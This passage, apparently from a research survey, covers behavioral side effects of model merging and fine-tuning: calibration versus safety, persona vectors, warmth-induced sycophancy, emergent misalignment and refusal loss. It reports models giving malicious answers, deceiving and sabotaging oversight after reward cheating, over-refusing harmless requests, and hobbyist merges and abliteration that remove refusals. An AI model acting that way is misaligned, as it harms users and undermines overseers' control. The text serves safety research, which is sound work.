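The searcher would end up with a model close to the base model. The Gemma and Qwen merges improved on both calibration and accuracy, so anyone who checked only those two measures would not notice the other inherited behaviors until the model ignored instructions or produced something offensive.

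Comparing the candidates with each other might not reveal the problem either. Among the nine Gemma merges, calibration error and ToxiGen score have a correlation of about 0.86, so the better-calibrated merges are clearly less safe. But the nine Qwen merges all score between 57.8 and 59.3 on ToxiGen, and the best-calibrated one scores highest. Each of them is still more than 23 points below the instruction-tuned parent, so the loss came from merging itself and depended very little on which merge was selected.

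These experiments can't show whether overconfidence and safe behavior depend on the same mechanism, because Hu and colleagues used one mixing share for the whole model. Every trait that instruction tuning had changed could vary only with that share. The researchers suggest using different shares for different layers but did not test this.

The side effects of better calibration also varied from model to model. At a share of 0.9, Llama 3.1 8B kept its accuracy and its calibration error fell from 0.19 to 0.06, but it followed only 39.2% of instructions, down from 73.0%. At the same share, Gemma 3 12B's instruction-following score fell by only one point.

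Good calibration in the parents may make merging harder. Yoshida and colleagues trained image classifiers to be less confident before merging them. The parents were about as accurate as before, but the merged models' accuracy relative to the parents fell by up to 24%. They recommend making parents overconfident before merging and calibrating the merged model afterward. Someone who chooses parents because they merge well could therefore end up with overconfident ones.

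### Merges that keep or restore safety

Merging can also restore safety. In addition to the SLERP merges described above, Thakkar and colleagues added the task vectors of the medical and the safety-trained model, each at full strength, to the original Llama 3. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned safety-trained chat models on ordinary tasks, which often made them less safe, and then averaged each fine-tuned model with the chat model it started from (*Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*).

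In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model to answer harmful prompts safely, then mixed some of its layers into the corresponding layers of the task-trained model. They did this only for layers whose change during task training lined up poorly with the difference between a safety-trained model and its base version.

The table gives one example from each study. The tests differ, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

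| Study and task | Task score before merging | After | Unsafe answers before merging | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thakkar and colleagues, medicine | 61.4 | 61.3 | 32.2% | 0.3% |
| Farn and colleagues, medicine | 57.1 | 57.4 | 30.1% | 0.3% |
| Djuhera and colleagues, mathematics | 78.2 | 78.5 | 28.3% | 8.8% |

Farn and colleagues chose the mixing share by task performance alone, so their result is a counterexample to the idea that selecting for skill must reduce safety. The close relationship between the parents helps explain the result, since one was just the other after a short round of fine-tuning. Moving partway back toward the original model removed most of the safety damage while keeping the new skill, so the candidates that did best on the task also contained plenty of the safe parent. In Hammoud and colleagues' merges, the specialists had been through much more separate training,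 and nothing in a search for expertise favored keeping the chat model's share high.

Thakkar and colleagues added the parents' task vectors together instead of averaging them, because averaging would have halved each one. Scores fell when they tried coefficients below 1. The method still failed with a mathematics specialist from the Qwen2.5 family, producing a merged model that was worse at mathematics and less safe than the specialist. The researchers suspect that mathematical reasoning is especially sensitive to changes in the weights.

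SafeMERGE depends on choosing the right layers. When Djuhera and colleagues chose layers by their weights' distance from the safe direction instead of by angle, the mathematics score fell to 42.1 and unsafe answers rose to 17.4%. Large changes in a layer were often useful for the task and harmless to safety. This fits the idea that safety and mathematical skill are at least partly separable in these models, and that a merge can separate them if it treats layers differently.

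Merging did not always reduce unsafe answers. In one of the twelve combinations of model and task that Farn and colleagues tested, involving Qwen2.5 and software tools, unsafe answers on one set of prompts rose from 8.1% to 9.4% after merging. The main results of all three studies cover safety, task skill and sometimes general ability, but not truthfulness or calibration, so changes in those could have gone unnoticed.

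### Varied prose and knowing when to stop

A merged model can also inherit technical conventions from its parents, such as the special marker a language model produces to end its reply. Different fine-tuned models may use different markers. The maker of a series of 70-billion-parameter storytelling merges combined many models to get more varied prose, and some of the merges then had trouble ending their replies.

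According to the maker, the parents used different end markers, so averaging spread the probability too thinly among them. Suppose three parents each give their own marker a 90% chance at the end of a story. If merging averaged those chances, each marker would get 30%, and software that stops at only one of them would often let the text run on. This is only a rough picture, because merging averages weights, not probabilities. The maker published no measurements.

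The problem also limited the choice of merging method. Smoother averaging reduced the parents' tendency to moralize mid-story, such as by calling for equality during a fight with a dragon, but it also blurred the stop marker. TIES preserved the marker, though the model's maker had avoided that method for fear of strengthening the parents' bad mannerisms.

The eventual solution was to average only base models that used the same marker, then add the storytelling models with TIES. Choosing parents that share a trait removes most of the variation in it that selection could act on. If every candidate ends its replies the same way, picking the one with the best prose can't make the endings worse.

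## Changes of tone and character that spread to other behaviors

Two behaviors can also change together because a model has learned to associate both with the same kind of character. For example, training a model to be less cheerful could also make it flatter people less, take more risks or care less about rules, if it associates those habits with less cheerful people.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, give a detailed version of this hypothesis in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a model first learns to imitate many characters, because predicting text by and about people requires some representation of their personalities. In their account, later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which answers users. They are unsure how much of a model's behavior this explains.

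A narrow shared mechanism, such as the attention heads that support both refusal and false answers, links only the behaviors that depend on it. A shared character should link many behaviors, including some that no test of the target behavior comes near. To tell the two apart, a searcher can measure several behaviors in every candidate and look at the whole pattern of correlations. Suppose that each behavior depends on one character score plus independent variation of its own, and that the correlations with the score are 0.8 for cheerfulness, 0.6 for flattery, 0.5 for false claims and 0.4 for refusals. The correlation between any two behaviors is then the product of their two figures, such as 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 for cheerfulness and flattery. This makes certain products equal:

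r(cheerfulness, flattery) × r(false claims, refusals) = 0.48 × 0.20 = 0.096

r(cheerfulness, false claims) × r(flattery, refusals) = 0.40 × 0.24 = 0.096

If a narrow component linked only cheerfulness and flattery, all the other correlations would be zero. If a second component linked false claims and refusals, the product of the correlations within these two pairs would be positive, and the product of the correlations across the pairs would be zero.

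Candidates that differ only in how much of one model is mixed in also produce this pattern, so it doesn't prove a shared character. A stronger test is to push the winning candidate's activations back toward the old character. If cheerfulness, flattery and refusals return together, they probably depend on something broader than a component shared by two of them.

### Removing forced positivity

Hobbyists have made several models to reduce forced positivity. One of the best known is Negative_LLAMA_70B, a version of Llama 3.3 70B released in January 2025. According to its maker's description, copied on Hugging Face's *Negative_LLAMA_70B-NVFP4* page, the change is slight. A character who walks a long way gets sore legs, and one the user provokes in role-play may hit back. The maker also reports few refusals and is "pretty sure" the original Llama is smarter.

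The maker deliberately added training data to reduce refusals, including Wikipedia material on controversial topics, so the drop in refusals may not be a correlated response to the drop in cheerfulness, though it looks like one. The prose style also changed, because more than half of the training data came from books. Intelligence seemed to fall too, but that is only an impression, because the maker published no standard benchmark results after repeated attempts to submit the model to a leaderboard failed.

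*Negative Drummer* is a merge of two models. Its maker found the prose of one of them, Negative_LLAMA, too dry. The merge took its middle layers mostly from Negative_LLAMA and its first and last layers mostly from the other, wordier model. Negative_LLAMA's dryness could be a side effect of removing cheer or a result of the choice of books, and one user's opinion isn't enough to tell which.

A group that includes the maker of Negative_LLAMA combined merging with fine-tuning to make another model, *Pernicious Prophecy 70B* (2025), aiming to reduce both censorship and positivity bias. When makers pursue both goals at once, their models will tend to be both darker and less likely to refuse, even if nothing inside a model connects the two traits.

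All of this evidence is anecdotal, and nobody seems to have published a controlled test of removing forced positivity alone. Researchers could run one by fine-tuning two copies of a model on stories of equal length and quality, one copy on stories with cheerful endings and the other on stories without them, and leaving out any material meant to reduce refusals. The closest published experiment changed the warmth of a model's answers instead of the mood of its stories.

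### Training models to be warmer or colder

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real conversations between people and chatbots and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbots' 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing their content. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations and compared each with its original version on factual questions, medical questions and conspiracy theories.

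Warm models made more mistakes on all four tests. Error rates rose by an average of 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The increase was larger when the user expressed sadness or a mistaken belief.

| What the user's message included | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference toward the model | 5.2 |
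| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Three checks help to rule out other causes. Scores for general knowledge and mathematics stayed about the same, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test, so general damage doesn't explain most of the errors. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect from 7.4 points to 7.0. The researchers also fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the increase in errors.

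The rewritten replies might have contained new mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues compared only 50 of them with the originals, and even if all 50 were faithful, up to about 6% of the rest might not have been. However, instructing three of the original models to be warm, without training them, also tended to make them less accurate. That effect was smaller and less consistent, but faulty training data can't have caused it.

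The cold models' accuracy mostly stayed the same or improved, which is encouraging for someone who wants a less cheerful model. But the researchers trained them to be brief and neutral, and a model could learn both and still end every story happily.

The results also suggest a limit to how far a change of character spreads. Warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates on AdvBench. If one broad dimension of friendliness controlled all of these behaviors, refusals should have changed too. But the test can't exclude a small increase in refusals, because AdvBench requests are so blatant that chat models already refuse nearly all of them, as Mahmoud and colleagues found with Llama 3 8B.

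### Personality traits as directions and adapters

Researchers have also looked for traits inside models. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. To find one, researchers prompt a model to show the trait, prompt it to show the opposite, and subtract the average activations:

v = average activation with the trait − average activation with its opposite

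Chen and colleagues found such vectors in 2025 for traits including evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. According to Marks and colleagues, adding a vector to a model's activations produced the corresponding behavior, and both prompts and training data could move a model along the vector. The evil vector broke down into narrower features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, as one would expect if a single broad trait connects several kinds of bad behavior.

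*The Assistant Axis* (2026) extended the method to 240 traits, from speculative to acerbic, and looked for the main dimensions along which their vectors differed. It also mapped roles, and Marks and colleagues report that the Assistant lay at one end of an axis, near helpful professionals. A model pushed toward the other end seemed to forget that it was an AI assistant. The same axis existed in models without assistant training, where it seemed to represent similar human characters. Emotional conversations could also move a model away from the Assistant's end.

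Testing a candidate model's tone with prompts may miss some of these changes. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) uses persona vectors to audit open-weight models because prompting alone doesn't reveal which behaviors a model suppresses or resists.

#### Adapters for five traits

*Persona Cartography* (2026) changed the weights instead of the activations. The researchers trained pairs of adapters (the added weights that LoRA trains), one to raise and one to lower each of the five traits that psychologists most often use to describe human personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Researchers can scale, reverse or combine adapters like task vectors. The study covered six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, though most of the detailed tests used Llama 3.1 8B.

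Each adapter changed its own trait more than the other four, but it also changed at least one of the others. Some pairs of adapters for different traits also had high cosine similarity. These correlations could come from how the model represents character or from the training examples, which a larger model wrote. If that larger model described agreeable people as conscientious too, the agreeableness adapter would have learned both traits.

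Some side effects are hard to predict from a trait's name. Lowering agreeableness made Llama more likely to comply with harmful requests, although a disagreeable person might be expected to refuse more often. The researchers defined agreeableness to include altruism, trust and compliance, so the adapter may have reduced concern for others more than willingness to obey.

Raising agreeableness made the model harder to trick into harmful answers, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Adding the conscientiousness adapter kept most of the protection with little increase in those refusals. Searching over both traits might therefore avoid a side effect of varying only one.

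Reversing a change can help separate a real link from an effect of the training method. If two traits are linked, raising one and lowering it should move the other in opposite directions. The researchers also trained adapters to raise and lower initiative, a trait they had found by analyzing 2,500 of the model's conversations. Both adapters made the model less cautious about what it claimed to know, which a simple correlation between initiative and caution can't explain. A control adapter, trained to leave all five personality traits unchanged, also made the model apologize more often for mistakes it hadn't made. The increase was almost as large as with the adapter for high agreeableness.

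### Emergent misalignment

Experiments that taught models to do one thing badly show that a narrow change can spread to other behaviors. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on code with hidden security flaws, sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* reports that some models fine-tuned this way wrote fantasies about ruling the world or chose Hitler as their ideal dinner guest.

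In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues repeated and extended the experiment at OpenAI. The original data consisted of 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with insecure answers. They added eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions each. For every question they generated correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers, and they trained separate copies of GPT-4o on each kind.

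The researchers tested the models on 44 unrelated prompts, such as a request for ways to make money quickly. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. They resampled incoherent answers to avoid mistaking a broken model for a misaligned one.

| Training | Behavior on unrelated prompts |
|---|---|
| Correct advice or secure code | No broad misalignment |
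| Wrong advice in any of the eight subjects, or insecure code | Broad misalignment |
| The same wrong answers, in a GPT-4o without safety training | Broad misalignment, to a similar degree |
| Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers | Broad misalignment |
| Reinforcement learning in which a model cheated on real coding tasks | More deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment |
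| Insecure code, followed by 200 examples of good behavior | No remaining misalignment |

The most important control is the group of models trained on correct answers. Their training used the same questions, format and amount of training, so the wrong answers must have caused the difference. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than absurd ones. Misalignment generally increased with size among versions of GPT-4o large enough to stay coherent.

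Before the fine-tuning on wrong answers, the version without safety training complied with nearly everything, and the researchers classed 7% of its answers as misaligned. Those answers came from a few narrow areas, such as conversations with vulnerable users, and the model showed no general malice. A model can therefore lack refusals without being malicious. However, OpenAI trained this one to be helpful, and a model selected or edited to remove refusals might differ.

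#### Why a wrong answer might suggest a character

Marks and colleagues explain the spread by asking what kind of character would give each training answer. A character who hides flaws in someone's code is probably careless or malicious, so training on such answers makes the model more likely to take on a careless or malicious character.

Bayes' rule gives a rough picture. Suppose the model initially gives a 95% chance to a careful assistant and 5% to a malicious one. The careful assistant would write insecure code 2% of the time and the malicious one 60%. After one insecure answer, the chance of the malicious character is

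(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 61%

If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps to teach a security class, both characters would have supplied it, say 90% of the time, so the chance of the malicious one would have stayed at 5%. Training doesn't literally perform this calculation, but experiments match the prediction. When researchers added an explicit request for insecure code to each training prompt, training on the same answers no longer made the model broadly misaligned.

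Training itself may partly explain why these changes spread. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* found that a model can learn to misbehave only on the training task, but that general misbehavior is a more stable and efficient solution. Experts in a pre-registered survey had failed to predict emergent misalignment. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* presents early evidence for another cause, the constraints on how fine-tuning adjusted the model.

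#### Persona features

Wang and colleagues also looked for what had changed inside GPT-4o, using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They ranked the features by how much their activity rose after training on wrong answers. They then tested the top 1,000 by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations or subtracting it while the model writes.

One feature stood out, which the researchers named the toxic persona. Steering the original GPT-4o toward it produced misaligned answers, which became less common when the misaligned models were steered away from it. In ordinary text, the feature activated on quotations from morally questionable characters. It was active in every misaligned model they examined, whether the training had covered cars or medicine. This fits the character hypothesis well, because a single feature that existed before the fine-tuning controlled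 misalignment across many subjects.

A later post, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025), examined the features whose activity had fallen most. The feature with the largest drop was most active on the marker that begins each assistant reply. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model and left almost no incoherent answers, but reducing it in the original model produced little misalignment. OpenAI therefore describes the toxic features as driving misalignment and the assistant features as protecting against it.

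Two findings are relevant to forced positivity. One of the ten features that worked best at restoring good behavior responds to sad news and deep remorse, so a gloomy tone isn't the same as a malicious character. Reducing the assistant feature made answers more creative and whimsical, while increasing it made them clear, neutral and practical. Someone who selects candidates for livelier fiction might therefore favor those with a weaker assistant feature and lose some of its protection, even if tests showed no malice, though nobody has checked whether this happens.

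Some evidence doesn't fit a simple exchange of one character for another. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* compared models trained on insecure code with original models told to play toxic characters. The insecure-code models' answers clustered near the top of the rating scale, while the role-playing models' answers were more structured. Models trained on secure code changed much less. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning had damaged the models' general ability to represent characters. If so, side effects could be more erratic than they would be if a model had taken on a coherent new personality.

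### The piggyback hypothesis

The piggyback hypothesis is another explanation, and it doesn't depend on the model taking on a character. Under this hypothesis, a learned behavior spreads through input features that the training prompts share with other prompts. For example, a chat program puts unrelated questions, such as one about coding and one about medicine, inside the same template, the fixed markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. If training ties a bad habit partly to the template, the habit can appear wherever the template is used.

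A model with two input features shows how. The first feature stands for code and the second for the chat template, so a coding question in a chat is (1, 1). The strength of the bad habit is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. If training starts from zero and raises the habit to 1 on coding questions, gradient descent changes both weights equally, to (0.5, 0.5). Other prompts then give these results:

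| Prompt | Features | Strength of habit | After also training on good medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding question in a chat | (1, 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Medical question in a chat | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Medical question outside a chat | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Medical question with code in it | (1, 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In the last column, training has moved the weights to (1, 0). The model behaves well on ordinary medical questions but badly when code appears.

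Experiments on real models have found something similar. Researchers tried to prevent emergent misalignment by mixing in harmless data, by training on good behavior afterward, or by adding explicit requests for the bad answers. The resulting models could behave well on standard tests and still give malicious answers when a prompt contained cues from the harmful training data. Wang and colleagues' finding that 200 good examples removed all misalignment may therefore hold only for prompts without such cues.

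The hypothesis can also explain why explicit requests for insecure code prevent most of the spread. Such a request adds a third input feature, which absorbs part of the change. If this feature is three times as strong as the other two, the coding prompt becomes (1, 1, 3), and the weights needed to reach 1 are (1/11, 1/11, 3/11). The model then shows the habit at a strength of only 0.09 when asked an ordinary medical question in a chat.

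Shared inputs are better at explaining where a behavior spreads than what spreads. If the template alone caused the spread, a model trained on insecure code might insert code into medical answers or make technical mistakes, but we wouldn't particularly expect it to talk about enslaving people. Some internal connection between bad code and malice seems necessary, and the toxic persona feature is a good candidate.

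Both explanations may be partly right. The assistant feature that OpenAI found was most active on a template marker, so the template itself could trigger the character. Training a model on insecure code in one template and testing it in another could help separate the two explanations. Shared inputs would matter more if the malicious behavior mostly disappeared, while the character would matter more if the behavior remained at full strength in prompts that shared almost nothing with the training data.

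### Refusal lost through harmless fine-tuning

Refusal can weaken even when the training data contain nothing wrong or harmful. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 versions of eight chat models by fine-tuning them on five harmless datasets: two of general instructions and answers (Alpaca and Dolly), one of programming instructions, one of school mathematics and one of medical exam questions. In 84 versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

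How much refusal weakened depended on the kind of training data. In the seven main models, the Alpaca data weakened refusal in all 21 versions trained on it, Dolly in 18 of 21, and the programming instructions in 15 of 21. Mathematics and medical questions usually had little effect, although mathematics weakened refusal by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo 2 13B. Changing the random seed typically shifted the result by 5 points, and once by 26.

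Cao and colleagues wanted to know whether the models had lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests or had kept it and refused less anyway. They trained linear probes on each original model to tell the two kinds of request apart, then applied those probes to its fine-tuned versions without retraining them. This shows whether the original probes can still detect the distinction after fine-tuning, whereas a probe trained on each new version could detect it even if the model now represented it differently.

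They read the activations at the end of the user's request and at the last template marker before the model's answer. At each point they measured separation, which is the gap between the probe's average scores for harmful and harmless requests, divided by the typical spread of the scores. The table gives separation as a share of the original model's, so 1 means no loss.

| Model | Harmful compliance, original | After fine-tuning that weakened refusal | Separation kept, end of request | Separation kept, just before the answer |
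|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 34–59% | 1.00–1.06 | 0.27–0.34 |
| Ministral 8B | 24.3% | 46–92% | 1.00–1.07 | 0.44–0.49 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 1.0% | 12–48% | 0.97–1.04 | 0.20–0.45 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.1% | 13–22% | 1.00–1.02 | 0.57–0.76 |

At the end of the request, the probes worked as well as before, even in a model that complied with 92% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, the models that refused less had lost on average more than half of the separation between harmful and harmless requests, because the harmful requests had moved toward the harmless ones. The requests that a model went on to answer had moved furthest. The median separation was 0.87 in models that still refused and 0.38 in models that refused less.

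These results resemble what happened to truthfulness after refusal removal, where information about true statements stayed readable but influenced the answers less. They are partly reassuring for anyone worried that a search will produce a model slower to recognize harm, because they show that a model can refuse less without representing harm less clearly, as happened here.

A probe can show that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it, so a fine-tuned model might still do worse if asked to rate how dangerous a request is. The near-perfect scores were also partly due to the harmful and harmless test requests coming from different collections. On requests from other sources, the probes were less accurate to begin with, and versions with weakened refusal kept 84% of the separation between harmful and harmless requests at the end of the request and 46% before the answer.

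Cao and colleagues didn't measure tone or other traits, so their results can't show whether instruction data changed the models' whole character. The location of the change, the last marker before the answer, fits both explanations of how behaviors spread. That marker appears in every chat, as the piggyback hypothesis requires, and the assistant feature in GPT-4o was most active at a similar marker. A different experiment suggests that behaviors other than refusal can also shift. After researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to show compassion toward animals, further training on general helpfulness left its compassion score at 35.7%, while training on programming left it at 65.2%.

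Tests in only one language may also miss a loss of refusal. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* trained three families of models on the same harmless material in nine languages. In some combinations of training and test language, the models complied with harmful requests up to four times as often as before, and general ability scores didn't show which combinations these were. Training in other languages often changed the models' activations less than training in English did, but it still pushed the models toward complying or refusing too often.

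### From fine-tuning to merges

Merging doesn't train the model further, so the pressure that makes general misbehavior easier to learn than narrow misbehavior is absent. Choosing the least cheerful of 200 merges can only favor characters that the parents and their combinations already provide.

Merging can pass on a change of character that fine-tuning has already produced. In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim computed task vectors from models fine-tuned on personality traits and transferred the traits by merging. The adapters in *Persona Cartography* also combined roughly by addition. Adding an adapter for low conscientiousness to one for high extraversion left both traits near the levels that each adapter produced alone, but the effects on the other three traits were harder to predict. A searcher could therefore get the intended mixture of tone along with unexpected changes in other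 traits.

When a searcher selects merged models for low cheerfulness, the other behaviors that change depend on where the candidates' cheerfulness comes from. Suppose the searcher merges a chat model with one of Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models in different proportions. The least cheerful candidates would contain the least of the warm model and would probably make fewer factual mistakes. If the searcher instead merges the chat model with Negative_LLAMA, the least cheerful candidates would contain the most of Negative_LLAMA, whose maker trained it to refuse less, so they would probably refuse less too.

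Fine-tuning experiments also don't measure the size of a correlated response. Warmth training raised errors by 7.4 points on average, but this doesn't show how much of the variation in errors among merges is related to warmth. A searcher would have to score many candidates on both warmth and errors, preferably using several cheerful and several dark parents trained on different data. If darker candidates refused less only when Negative_LLAMA was among the parents, its training data would be the likely reason.

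## Telling a linked behavior from damage and measurement error

Suppose the candidate that refuses least also scores lower on truthfulness than the original model. Refusal and truthfulness may be linked, but it's also possible that the edit damaged the model in general, that the tests of the two models differed, or that the link exists only in this model.

| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
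|---|---|---|
| General damage | Make random edits of equal size to the original model | Truthfulness falls about as far |
| A change in measurement | Run both models with identical software, settings and prompts | The difference disappears |
| A link in this model only | Repeat the edit in another model family | Truthfulness holds steady or rises |

A linked behavior, damage and measurement error can all contribute to the same change. Suppose truthfulness seems to fall by 7 points after an edit. If correcting a faulty prompt removes 1 point of the difference, and random edits lower truthfulness by 2 points on average, about 4 points remain to be explained by something specific to the edit. If the same edit lowers truthfulness by only 1 point in another model family, there is no good reason to expect a 4-point loss in a third.

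### Random edits of equal size

To match a random edit to a real one, let ΔW be the change the real edit makes to one of the model's weight tables, W, and let N be a table of random numbers of the same shape. The size of a table, written |N|, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The randomly edited table is then

W + N × |ΔW|/|N|

If |ΔW| is 2 and |N| is 50, the searcher multiplies the random numbers by 0.04. Matching each layer separately is best because the same amount of noise may do more harm in one layer than in another.

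Erasing a random direction from the activations is a weaker control. In a space with 5,120 dimensions, an activation of length 100 typically has a component of about 1.4 along a random direction. If its component along the refusal direction is 20, erasing the refusal direction moves the activation about 14 times as far, so finding that the random erasure did no harm would prove little.

Random controls have strengthened the evidence for some links and weakened it for others. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing activations along a direction associated with declining to answer altered how often models declined. Random directions had no clear systematic effect, but that control used only one run.

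Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) tested whether a model can tell that someone else wrote the opening of its reply (*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*). They asked models whether they had meant what they wrote, and compared the answers for replies with and without a forced opening. Removing the refusal direction brought the difference close to zero, but in most cases removing a random direction also reduced it. The ability may therefore be fragile, and losing it is weak evidence that it shares a mechanism with refusal.

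One or two random edits aren't enough for a comparison. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) describes a preliminary test in which switching off one attention head cut a model's GSM8K accuracy from 68.8% to 1.4%. Three random heads from early layers were then switched off one at a time. The first lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, the second raised it by 1.8, and the third lowered it by 45.4. The first two alone would have made random removals look harmless. The paper recommends testing 10 to 20 random heads for each group of layers.

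The number of random edits also limits how strong the evidence can be. If the real edit were no different from the random ones, it would still do the most harm one time in 4 against three random edits, and one time in 20 against 19.

Even a well-matched random edit can't rule out every kind of damage. A model may rely heavily on the refusal direction for other tasks, in which case erasing any direction it uses as heavily would do similar harm. To test this, a researcher could erase a direction along which the model's activations have a similarly large component, but which represents something unrelated, such as formal language.

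### Refusal and ability under random changes

Refusal and general ability respond differently to random noise. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) added noise to the weights of four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, increasing it in steps up to half the size of each layer's weights, and tested every noisy copy on 80 harmful requests. Refusal held steady under small changes, a region the researchers called a safety basin, and then collapsed abruptly. Scores on mathematics, history and policy questions were highest without noise and declined gradually as it increased.

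This gives a rough way to recognize damage. If random damage had stopped a model from refusing, its general abilities should have declined too. A model that rarely refuses but keeps its general scores, like the one at the Swiss court, doesn't fit that pattern. But Peng and colleagues didn't test truthfulness, so it isn't clear whether truthfulness would decline gradually or collapse.

The exact edge of the basin may depend on the direction of the noise. Peng and colleagues averaged over three random directions, after finding that more made little difference in one model. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which builds on their work, used 100. Candidates inside the basin barely differ in refusal, so a searcher who picks the one with the lowest score is choosing mostly by chance.

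More recent studies, such as the one by Gan and Isola, have selected among randomly changed copies of a model for other skills, but some of the selected copies' improvement may not be real. Gröger and colleagues repeated the search on 18 models, choosing the 20 best copies by their scores on 32 questions and retesting them on 64 new ones. On GSM8K, only one in five of these copies, on average, was still fluent and at least 10 points better than the original. Some of those may also have scored well by chance, since a score based on 64 questions has a standard error of up to 6 points.

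When someone searches for a model that refuses less, lucky measurement errors would exaggerate the fall in refusal but not the change in truthfulness, as long as they measured truthfulness with separate prompts.

Small random changes to a model's weights may also do little more than alter its preference for certain words. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* tested this by approximating weight noise as a simple shift in the score of each possible next word. The approximation reproduced 89.7% of the changes in word choice at the usual noise level, but only 25.3% when the noise was six times larger. In one chemistry test, selected copies of a small model voted on each answer and scored 24.9%, far above ordinary sampling. They picked the most common answer 76% of the time, but picking it every time would have scored 31.9%.

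A shift in word choice could also link refusal and truthfulness. A candidate that has become less likely to write "no" might refuse less and agree with more false claims. Both changes would be real, but they would come only from the change in word choice. A searcher could test this by lowering the score for "no" in the unedited model and seeing whether both behaviors change.

### Prompts, templates and scoring

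Two models may score differently because they received different text. In *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026), random changes to prompt wording lowered accuracy in all seven models tested, by 7% to 36%, though one of the smaller drops was not statistically significant. The system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, can matter even more. When Peng and colleagues removed it from one Mistral model, the model's safety score fell from 74.1 to 20.8 with its weights unchanged.

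Scoring rules can also create false differences. Peng and colleagues counted refusals by searching for certain phrases, so one model without safety training seemed to refuse some requests when it was only repeating a system prompt that contained those phrases. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) reports that giving models five worked examples raised scores on a set of reasoning tasks by 21.7 points under strict scoring, but by only 1.4 when the content alone counted. The examples had mostly taught the models the required format. In that study, switching between sampling words and always choosing the most likely one changed the average gains by less than a point.

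A fault that affects some candidates and not others can create a trait correlation by itself. Suppose refusal and truthfulness are unrelated across a large batch, with standard deviations of 5 and 2.5 points. If half of the candidates, picked at random, have a faulty prompt that lowers refusal by 10 points and truthfulness by 5, the fault alone gives the two scores a covariance of 12.5. It also doubles both variances, to 50 and 12.5. The correlation becomes

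12.5/√(50 × 12.5) = 0.5

Testing the candidates again with the same prompt would bring it back to zero.

### Stock predictions after refusal removal

*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared edited and original models on predicting whether a company's shares will rise or fall, a task that involves no refusals. If refusal removal affected only refusal, it should make no difference on this task.

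In the task, each model played the research director of a simulated investment fund. For each decision, every model read the same briefs from four analysts and the same debate between optimists and pessimists. It then predicted whether the share price would rise or fall, chose a time horizon, listed the risks and stated its confidence from 0 to 1. It also had to write one sentence arguing against its own decision, which Fafuła calls a confession. Short-term share prices are so hard to predict that a consistent difference between models should reflect their leanings rather than their skill.

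The briefs covered 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks, from March to July 2026. The four models were Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3 30B and an edited version of each from the same publisher. With five attempts at each prediction, each model made 5,400 predictions, for a total of 21,600. The original models never refused in their 10,800 predictions. On six sensitive prompts, used only to check the labels, the originals nearly always refused, while the edited versions refused at most 17% of the time.

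The table shows how each edited model differed from its original, with 95% confidence intervals for the first two measures. Fafuła calculated the intervals by resampling whole weeks because each model's 300 predictions for a week all reflected the same market news.

| Change after refusal removal | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of a rise, percentage points | +12.2 (8.5 to 16.0) | +7.4 (5.0 to 9.7) |
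| Average confidence | −0.008 (−0.010 to −0.006) | +0.109 (0.097 to 0.120) |
| Length of confession, words | +4.0 | +7.4 |
| Words of doubt, per 100 | −0.95 | −2.17 |
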